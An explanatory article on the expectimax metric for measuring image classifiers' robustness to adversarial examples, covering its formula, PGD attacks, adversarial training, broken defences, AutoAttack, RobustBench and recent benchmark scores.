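# The expectimax metric in adversarial robustness research and the attacks it misses

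## What does the expectimax metric measure?

The expectimax metric measures how often a machine learning model makes mistakes under attack. A tester draws examples at random from a test set, an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each one, and the metric is the average error that results. Researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them, usually report this number or its complement, robust accuracy. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the measure. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) named it "expectimax" and argued that it falls short of a true worst case because the attacker has to start from a randomly drawn example instead of choosing one.

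### Classifiers, test sets and attackers

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list ("dog", "airplane" and so on). Training adjusts the classifier's parameters on a set of labelled examples. The developer then checks it on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs widely used in the field, has ten classes and 10,000 test images. A model's clean error rate, r, is the share of unmodified test examples it gets wrong.

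The clean error rate predicts how a model will do in use only if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every training and test example comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that no example influences any other. A camera that photographs random passers-by roughly satisfies both assumptions. The data stop being identically distributed if someone fits a blurrier lens after training. They stop being independent if a man walks past fifty times because the camera misclassified him the first time.

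An attacker has no reason to respect either assumption. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The definition doesn't require a small or invisible change. Goodfellow's example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The definition also doesn't require the input to fool the model. If it did, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models.

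To score a model against an attacker, a tester first has to say what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, calls such a statement a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, since without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed. On knowledge, the usual division is between white-box attackers, who know everything about the model including its parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see outputs. (Usage varies. Goodfellow complained in the 2018 lecture that papers on "black box" attacks grant quite different amounts of access.)

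The perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make to a starting point, the unmodified example. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every change whose size stays under a limit called epsilon, or ε. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), lists the two common ways to measure size. The maximum norm limits the change to any one pixel, and the Euclidean norm limits the straight-line distance between the old image and the new. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can use the full allowance on every pixel at once. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), sets ε at 8 for CIFAR-10 on the standard brightness scale from 0 to 255, so every pixel can change by up to about 3% of the range.

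### The formula

Write f for the classifier, D for the distribution of examples x with correct labels y, and S for the perturbation set. The expectimax error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq y\}$ equals 1 if the classifier gives the changed input x + d any label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum over d therefore equals 1 if at least one permitted change causes an error, and 0 if none does. An image that fails under a single obscure change counts as much as one that fails under nearly all of them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these ones and zeros over randomly drawn examples. On a finite test set, this average is the fraction of images for which at least one permitted change causes an error.

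The expectimax error is the share of examples that an attacker can make the model misclassify, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. The attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so images that the model already misclassifies count toward the expectimax error. It therefore cannot be lower than r, the error rate on unaltered images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same expression with a loss in place of the indicator. A loss is a graded penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They also minimize the expression over the model's parameters. This turns the measure into a method for adversarial training, which looks for the parameters that let the attacker's best changes do the least damage.

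The label y in the formula belongs to the original image and stays fixed while the attacker changes x. Keeping it fixed is fair only if ε is too small to turn a dog into a cat. With a larger ε, even a perfect classifier scores badly. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that an error of zero is possible only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. If a 4 and a 9 lie closer together than that, the attacker can reach an image halfway between them from either one, and any label the classifier gives that image will be wrong for one of the two.

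Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks, as *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, acknowledges, so a published score depends on how well some attack algorithm searched. For a linear model, the maximum can be calculated without a search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained one such model, a logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total is high or low. If a maximum-norm limit lets each pixel change by at most ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. This shifts the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The model got 1.6% of the unmodified digits wrong, and 99% wrong with ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

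Random changes of the same size would shift the total far less. Each digit has 784 pixels. If all the weights had the same magnitude m, the worst change would shift the total by 784εm. Noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε at random mostly cancels out. Its average effect is zero, and its typical effect is about √784 εm, or 28εm. The maximum over these random changes is therefore much larger than the average, and the difference grows with the number of pixels.

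Training a network on random changes does little to protect it against worst-case changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies all ten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples they made for it. Two versions trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 17.9%.

### Five images and four options

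The formula contains one average and one maximum, and their order matters. In an invented example, a classifier labels five images, each of which can appear unchanged or with change A, B or C. The table shows the classifier's answers.

| | No change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Image 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Image 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
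| Image 4 | right | right | right | right |
| Image 5 | right | right | right | right |

The clean error rate is zero. What the error rate under attack is depends on who chooses what.

If the image and the option are both picked at random, all twenty cells are equally likely. Four of them are wrong, so the error is 20%. Both operations are averages, so their order doesn't affect the result.

Now suppose an attacker picks the change, but must commit to one change for all five images before seeing any of them. Change A breaks images 1 and 3, while B and C break one image each, so the attacker picks A and breaks 40% of the images. This is $\max_d \mathbb{E}_x$, which averages over the images for each change and then takes the largest average.

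Suppose the attacker can look at each image before choosing an attack. It uses A on image 1, B on image 2 and either A or C on image 3, but none of its attacks work on images 4 and 5. The resulting error of 60% is the expectimax error, $\mathbb{E}_x \max_d$. It differs from the 40% figure only in taking the maximum before the average.

Finally, if the attacker can also choose the image, it submits image 1 with change A, and the error is 100%. The calculation is now $\max_x \max_d$, with no average, and gives the true worst case.

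The classifier, the images and the changes are the same throughout. The order of the last three figures doesn't depend on the example. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each image can always choose the same one every time, so the extra freedom cannot make the attack weaker. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses this argument to prove that the error under a shared change never exceeds the error under changes tailored to each input. At the upper end of that order, Uesato and colleagues describe the expectimax quantity, which they call adversarial risk, as a proxy for worst-case risk and a lower bound on it.

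That bound can be very loose. When each answer is either right or wrong, the true worst-case error is 0% if no image within reach can fail and 100% if even one can. Suppose a better defence repaired images 1 and 2 and stopped change C from working on image 3. The expectimax error would fall from 60% to 20%, which would count as a large improvement on any benchmark. The true worst case would still be 100%, because image 3 would still fail under change A, and an attacker free to choose the starting image could keep submitting that input for as long as the model stayed in service.

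### One change for every input

Researchers have studied the 40% case, in which every image gets the same change, as a separate problem. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether adding one small pattern to any photograph could fool a network on most of them. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would fool it, then trims the pattern back to the permitted size.

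The patterns worked on images that were not used to make them. The team tested six networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and limited the change to 10 brightness levels per pixel. One pattern per network changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the photographs, depending on the network. These percentages include photographs whose original label was wrong, so they are not quite error rates. For GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, a pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the photographs.

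For these networks, the attacker lost surprisingly little by having to commit in advance. The restriction is also realistic. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen point to an attack that puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes. Whoever makes the sticker can't know those pictures in advance. The expectimax error overstates the risk from this kind of attack, but understates the risk from an attacker who picks the image.

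An attack can also fall between changing each image separately and applying one universal change to all of them. Mummadi and colleagues train models by splitting each batch of images into groups and computing one shared change per group. With groups of one, this is the expectimax calculation. Each time the group size doubles, the attacker's best result stays the same or falls, approaching the universal figure.

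### Where the name comes from

"Expectimax" is a term from game-playing programs, which look ahead by building a tree of possible moves and calculating a value for each position. In minimax search, the program assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program. To handle dice or opponents that move at random, expectimax search uses chance nodes, points in the tree where the program averages the values of the positions that might follow, weighted by their probability. Course slides from the University of Washington (2024) describe expectimax values as average-case and minimax values as worst-case.

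Minimax and expectimax can select different moves. Suppose one move always leads to a payoff of 10, and another leads to either 9 or 100. If an opponent chooses the outcome, the second move is worth 9, so minimax selects the first. If a fair coin flip determines the outcome, the second move is worth 54.5 on average, so expectimax selects the second.

In robustness testing, the tree has a chance node at the top, which selects a test image at random, and a max node below each image, where the attacker picks a change. In the five-image case, the three breakable images are worth 1 to the attacker and the other two are worth 0, so the tree is worth 0.6. If the attacker also chose the image, the top node would be a max node and the tree would be worth 1. In a game-playing program the maximiser is the program itself, whereas here it is the attacker, and the developer has already moved by training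 the model. The name still fits, and it also implies a criticism, because readers who know the game-playing term will recognise that the image is chosen at random when they might have expected an adversary to choose it.

Goodfellow used the word "expectimax" almost in passing in the March 2019 paper, explaining in brackets that the expectation is over i.i.d. test examples and the maximum is over the error that perturbations can cause. That May, he referred to the expectimax norm ball threat model in *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), an invited talk at a workshop on safe machine learning. Others adopted the term, including the security researcher Florian Tramèr, whose slides *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning* cite the talk and describe an "expectimax Lp" game. Lp is the family of norms that includes the maximum and Euclidean norms. Tramèr counts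 more than a thousand papers on this game between 2015 and 2019 and calls it a toy threat model.

### What the metric keeps from the i.i.d. assumptions

Goodfellow explains the shortfall using the two parts of "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed. In an ordinary test, examples come from the same distribution as the training data. In an expectimax test, the attacker modifies examples drawn at random from that distribution. The modified examples follow a distribution the model was not trained on, so the test and training examples are no longer identically distributed.

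They are still independent, however, because each starting point is drawn at random and nothing the attacker learned from the last image affects which image comes next. In Goodfellow's account, most research on adversarial examples had relaxed the "identical" assumption but kept the "independent" one. The metric measures the worst case over the attacker's changes, averaged over starting points. This is a reasonable model only when the attacker cannot choose the starting point.

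### A worst case over distributions

A mathematical result gives this diagnosis an exact form. Take the distribution D of ordinary examples, and consider every distribution D′ that someone could produce from it by moving each input a distance of at most ε and leaving its label alone. Some of these are harder for the classifier than others. The expectimax error on D equals the ordinary error on the hardest of them:

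$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq y\}\Big]\;=\;\sup_{D'}\ \Pr_{(x',y)\sim D'}\big[f(x')\neq y\big].$$

The symbol sup stands for the supremum, which is the maximum where one exists and otherwise the lowest value that no D′ exceeds.

The idea of the proof is to bound each side by the other. The right-hand side cannot exceed the left because an input that moves by at most ε cannot end up anywhere worse than the worst point within ε of where it began. It is also at least as large as the left, because moving every breakable input to a point within ε where the classifier fails gives a distribution that D′ is allowed to be, and the classifier's ordinary error on that distribution is the expectimax error.

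The technical difficulty is in sending every breakable input to a point where it fails. When there are infinitely many inputs, one has to prove that all those choices can be made at once and still give a probability distribution. Pydi and Jog address this problem because, they write, earlier work had often skipped it and some of the resulting proofs were wrong. They measure the distance between distributions with the ∞-Wasserstein metric, in which two distributions are within ε of each other exactly when some plan turns one into the other without moving any probability further than ε.

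Their conditions are mild. For inputs that are lists of numbers, such as images, the loss must be Lebesgue measurable in the input. If the loss only records whether an answer is right or wrong, this roughly means that the set of misclassified inputs has a well-defined volume. In more general complete, separable metric spaces, the loss must be upper semi-analytic, as every Borel measurable function is, and probabilities must be defined on a slightly enlarged collection of sets. An ordinary neural network meets both conditions on the loss because its scores vary continuously with its input. For two-class problems with Borel decision regions, Pydi and Jog also show that some fixed rule for moving each point achieves the worst case exactly, so an attacker gains nothing by randomising.

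*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka with observing as early as 2017 that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a similar equivalence using a distance that becomes infinite if any label changes, which rules out changes to labels.

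The expectimax error is a worst case over distributions, not over inputs. In the five-image example, each image has a probability of one fifth. The hardest distribution the attacker can reach applies change A to images 1 and 3, applies change B to image 2, and leaves images 4 and 5 unchanged. The classifier's error on this distribution is 60%. The attacker can't raise it to 100% because no permitted change makes the classifier fail on image 4 or 5, and the attacker can't make the other three images appear more often. In ten thousand independent draws from this distribution, about four thousand will be images that the attacker can't break.

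## Why did it become the standard benchmark target?

The expectimax metric became standard because a program can estimate it without a human judge and because training can lower it directly. It took its present form in 2014, became a training objective in 2017, and gained a standard attack and a public leaderboard in 2020. During those years, researchers repeatedly found that published scores were too high. They kept the metric but developed stronger attacks and stricter rules for running them.

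### From a distance to an error rate

The paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples" used a different measure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured how far an image has to move before a network misclassifies it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n.$$

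The last condition keeps each of the n pixels within its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the model is a neural network, so the team used an approximate optimiser that balances the size of the change against the loss on label l.

The search found a nearby adversarial example for every image in every network. With no limit on the size of the change, the error rate would have been 100% for all of them, so the researchers compared the networks by average distortion. On handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1, a network with 1.64% test error needed an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square). A heavily regularised linear classifier needed 0.14, although it got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong. Random noise did much less damage. With a standard deviation of 1, it made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

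A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues turned the measurement around by fixing the size of the change and counting the errors. The two measures are closely related. Let ρ(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail on x, with ρ(x) = 0 if it already fails. If both measures use the same norm, then

$$\text{expectimax error at }\varepsilon\;=\;\Pr\big[\rho(x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

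The older measure is the average of ρ, while the expectimax metric is the share of images for which ρ is within the limit ε. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A fails at a distance of 0.01 on half its images and 0.20 on the rest, and model B fails at 0.06 on all of them. Model A has the better average distance, 0.105 against 0.06, but with ε at 0.05 it has an expectimax error of 50% and model B has an error of zero.

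Fixing ε also allowed a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. A network can produce all these numbers in a single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses. The attack then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

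$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. On a linear classifier that separates two classes, this gives the exact maximum. On a deep network it is a guess, which works to the extent that the network behaves linearly inside the norm ball. The guess turned out to be good enough to do serious damage. With ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images with ε at 0.1, on a scale where pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

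The speed mattered most for training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into their training data, but their optimiser was too slow for extensive experiments. With a one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every update. They gave equal weight to the losses on the original and altered images. The network's error on adversarial digits fell sharply, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In 2014, improving the expectimax score did not seem to reduce clean accuracy, but most of the strong defences that followed lost some.

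### Copying labels from nearby images

A test set has labels only for its own images, but an attacker can submit any input, so someone would have to label every attack image by hand to score the classifier. Goodfellow called this slow and expensive in the 2018 lecture. It would be unworkable for adversarial training, since each pass over the 60,000 MNIST training digits creates 60,000 new images to label.

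If ε is too small to change an image's class, every image in the norm ball shares the original's label, so a program can check the classifier's answer against that label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this method in 2014 as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Szegedy and colleagues had relied on the same idea when they wrote that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter an image's class.

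Researchers have justified the limit ε in several ways, not all of which lead to the same value. The 2014 paper based its argument on sensor precision. An 8-bit camera discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity between images. Many defence papers assumed that an attacker has to be stealthy. In his lecture, Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible. He says ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ball lets the test cover more of the input space. Ideally the test would cover the whole space, but no one can label all of it.

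This view also affects the choice of norm. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8, although it was still plainly a 4. A Euclidean ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include digits of another class. Under the maximum norm, the noise has size 0.3 and the closest pair from different classes are 0.76 apart. That is more than twice 0.3, so balls of radius 0.3 around the two digits don't overlap. The maximum norm also stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to draw or erase a stroke.

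The argument depends on a distance that tracks class membership, and images have a tolerable one. For malware, Goodfellow suggested considering changes to the code that preserve what the program does. Those changes form a sensible perturbation set, but the set isn't a ball in any standard norm.

### Projected gradient descent

An attack image keeps the original image's label, so it can be scored automatically. The tester still has to find the worst image in the ball, and one large step is a crude way to search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

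1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check whether the classifier is wrong.

In symbols, with Π for the operation in step 4 and t for the number of steps taken so far,

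$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Take a pixel with an original value of 100, a limit of 8 and a step of 2. The pixel may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive. It moves to 107, and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. By now the other pixels have moved as well, so the gradient at this pixel may have changed sign. If it has, the next step takes the pixel back to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't make this correction because it looks at the gradient only once. (The name says "descent" because the algorithm descends on the negative of the loss.)

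Gradient ascent on the loss can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere in the ball. Earlier researchers had expected this to make finding the highest one intractable. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different local maxima that were far apart, but for any one image the loss values at these maxima were very similar, with no extreme outliers.

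From this, the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a proof of security usually assumes an attacker with limited computing power. They acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient methods rarely reach. The experiment supports a claim about gradient-based attacks, but the metric is defined over all permitted changes.

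### Adversarial training

PGD estimates the maximum inside the expectimax formula. Adversarial training then looks for parameters that make the average of those maxima small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in S}L(\theta,x+d,y)\Big].$$

Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. To train a neural network this way, the program takes a small batch of training images, runs PGD on each one against the current network, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, using their original labels. It makes new adversarial examples for the next batch because the updated network has different weaknesses. Unlike the 2014 method, this version trains only on altered images. On CIFAR-10 the team used seven PGD steps, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of the one in ordinary training.

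Such updates may not make progress. Changing the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, so fixing one weakness might open another. Danskin's theorem gives some reassurance, because for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation provides a downhill direction for the maximum loss. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, since their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

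The method needed a strong attack and a large network. With a large ε, networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to the narrow set of examples those attacks produce and remained vulnerable to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label. For CIFAR-10, the team used a network ten times wider than the standard one. The table shows the accuracy of their final networks against white-box attackers.

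| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 (pixels 0–1) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (pixels 0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Mądry and colleagues presented their objective as a security guarantee. They argued that if the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted change will fool the network. This holds when the expectimax error is zero, except perhaps for inputs that have no chance of being drawn. But at 45.8% robust accuracy, more than half of the test images have an adversarial example close by. The objective made sense as a target partly because the team hoped training would eventually bring the error to zero, and their MNIST results gave some support for this. They also released their code and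 challenged others to break the networks.

The same expression now served as both the training objective and the test metric. By July 2018 the use of expectimax error was close to universal, and it was sometimes the only measure used. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed papers that defend against small perturbations for security reasons and found the same rules, a random starting point and a norm ball, in well over fifty of them. Many of the papers never stated these rules, so Gilmer and colleagues had to infer them from the experiments.

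### Why a score is only a bound

The formula contains a maximum, which PGD approximates with the best change it finds. When an attack succeeds on an image, the altured image is proof that anyone can check. When it fails, either the ball contains no harmful change or the attack missed one. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A certificate gives a bound from the other side. This is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's answer on a particular image. If the answer is also correct, the image counts as robust, whatever attacks people invent later. A failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists, since the proof technique may be too weak. Together, the two methods give

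$$\text{share with a certified correct answer}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{share that survived the attack}.$$

Suppose an attack breaks 50 out of 100 images and a certificate covers 30 of the others. The true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%, because the remaining 20 images may or may not be robust. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof technique would raise the lower bound.

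For a linear classifier with two classes, the bounds are equal because the largest possible shift in the total score is known to be ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Let m be the margin, or how far the total score is on the correct side of the decision threshold. If m is greater than ε‖w‖₁, that inequality is a certificate, and if m is smaller, the fast gradient sign method produces a working attack.

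Deep networks have no such formula. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact score is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP. Most published figures come from attacks, which can establish only upper bounds on accuracy. They describe these as bounds "in the wrong direction". Someone who wants to rely on a defence needs a lower bound.

The bounds can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy with ε at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the digits apart. The reported accuracy was possible only because the evaluation used nothing stronger than the one-step attack. The 2014 adversarial training results had a milder version of this problem. Goodfellow later acknowledged that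 attacks using more computation could break that model.

When an attack is weak, a developer can improve the reported score either by making the model more robust or by making the attack fail for some other reason. Readers can't tell which happened from the score alone, and the developer may not know either.

### Defences that did not hold up

The most common way to make an attack fail was to make the model's gradients useless to it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine non-certified defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but seven relied on gradients that an attack couldn't use. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially, under the threat model set in each defence's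 paper.

The faults were of three kinds, and each called for its own attack. Some defences "shattered" the gradient by passing the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as a denoising step g that returns roughly the image it received. Athalye and colleagues ran the denoiser as normal when computing the model's answer, but pretended on the backward pass that it had done nothing:

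$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Other defences randomised the input, which made the gradient from a single draw misleading, so the attack averaged the gradient over many draws. Defences that repeatedly processed the image before classifying it produced gradients that vanished or exploded, and a change of variables let the attack avoid differentiating through that processing.

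Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh, which Athalye and colleagues broke only partially, kept 55% on MNIST, but they concluded that its underlying principle offered no protection and that flaws in the implementation had obstructed their attack. The two remaining defences both used adversarial training. The team measured 47% on CIFAR-10 for the network by Mądry and colleagues, close to the original 45.8%. This helped establish adversarial training, and with it the expectimax objective, as the approach that survived scrutiny.

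Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a faulty evaluation, several of which follow from the logic of a maximum. A white-box attacker can ignore its extra knowledge, so it should never do worse than a black-box attacker. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so raising ε should never reduce the success rate. With no limit on the change, every classifier should fall to 0% accuracy. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. If a paper's results violate any of these rules, its attack has missed adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences with overstated robustness across the Athalye paper and two earlier ones by Carlini and Wagner. They found it "disquieting" that the literature relied so heavily on a single metric when later work so often overturned the reported values.

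Evaluation practice improved as more defence papers tested against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, hardly any defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team then re-tested thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and circumvented them all.

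They chose the defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence was broken. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, whether or not it held up. They didn't need new techniques. They thought the original evaluations had failed because of poor method, such as reusing an attack that had worked on an older defence without redesigning it for the new one. One of the thirteen defences replaced a standard component of the network with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which values are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradient is useless to an attacker. The designers intended this, even though researchers had known for years that hiding the gradient is an incomplete defence.

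In several other papers, the attack maximised a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked. The paper's main lesson was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning for each defence.

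### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The same year, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automatically runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third is FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's output scores, so a defence can't stop it by making the gradients useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

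This rule makes the combination stronger than its best member. Suppose two attacks each break 40 out of 100 images, with 25 in common. Either attack alone would give an estimate of 60% robust accuracy. Together they break 55 images, which lowers the estimate to 45%. Croce and Hein also found classifiers on which some of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

Before AutoAttack, the designers of a defence usually chose the number of steps, the step size and the loss function for their own evaluation, although they had the most to gain from a weak attack. AutoAttack's fixed settings took that choice away from them. A large re-test of published defences found that AutoAttack gave a tighter estimate of robustness than the original paper in almost every case.

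The public leaderboard RobustBench, which launched in 2020, made AutoAttack its standard test. Its maintainers also restricted which models could enter, to keep out defences that disable gradient attacks without making the model more robust. Because designers might tailor defences to AutoAttack, the maintainers invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack flagged that its estimate might be too high. Each entry shows the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. This is a reasonable compromise with the warning by Tramèr and colleagues, because the automatic test gives a comparable figure for every model and a human attacker can still lower it.

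The leaderboard also standardised the other choices. For CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, it uses an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the value Mądry and colleagues had used in 2017. Anyone with a new defence could run the same program on the same test set and get a number to compare with more than a hundred others. A researcher who preferred a different threat model would have had to give up that comparison.

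### Scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, which has four tracks.

| Track | Limit on the change | Models | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% |

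The best model on the main CIFAR-10 track has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Under AutoAttack, it misclassifies 2,472 of the 10,000 test images. It gets about 640 of those wrong without any attack, so the attack adds roughly 1,830 errors. Robust accuracy was 45.8% in 2017, but that figure comes from a weaker attack, so the true improvement is probably somewhat larger than the difference. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's data date from 2024. ImageNet scores are lower even though the perturbation limit is half as large.

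Recent gains have required large amounts of data and computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training pipeline for CIFAR-10 used 300 million distinct images, most of them synthetic, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It also cites scaling studies which suggest that more computing power alone is unlikely to make adversarially trained models as robust as humans.

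Habibi and colleagues' own defence tries to avoid using adversarial examples in training. They build the network from coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a consistent state, and first train it to predict one altered view of an image from another. They still use the usual test, with random CIFAR-10 test images, the maximum norm and an ε of 8/255. The defence averaged 76.63% over five training runs. This is higher than the leaderboard's best score, but they warn against a direct comparison because the oscillators start in random states, which meant using a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. An earlier defence, DiffPure, scored 71.29% under the same randomised protocol.

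Habibi and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, transfer attacks and tests with increasing attack strength to look for signs of gradient masking. These are the right checks, given how many randomised defences failed in 2018, but they don't replace an adaptive attack by someone trying to break this particular design.

### A toy game with a purpose

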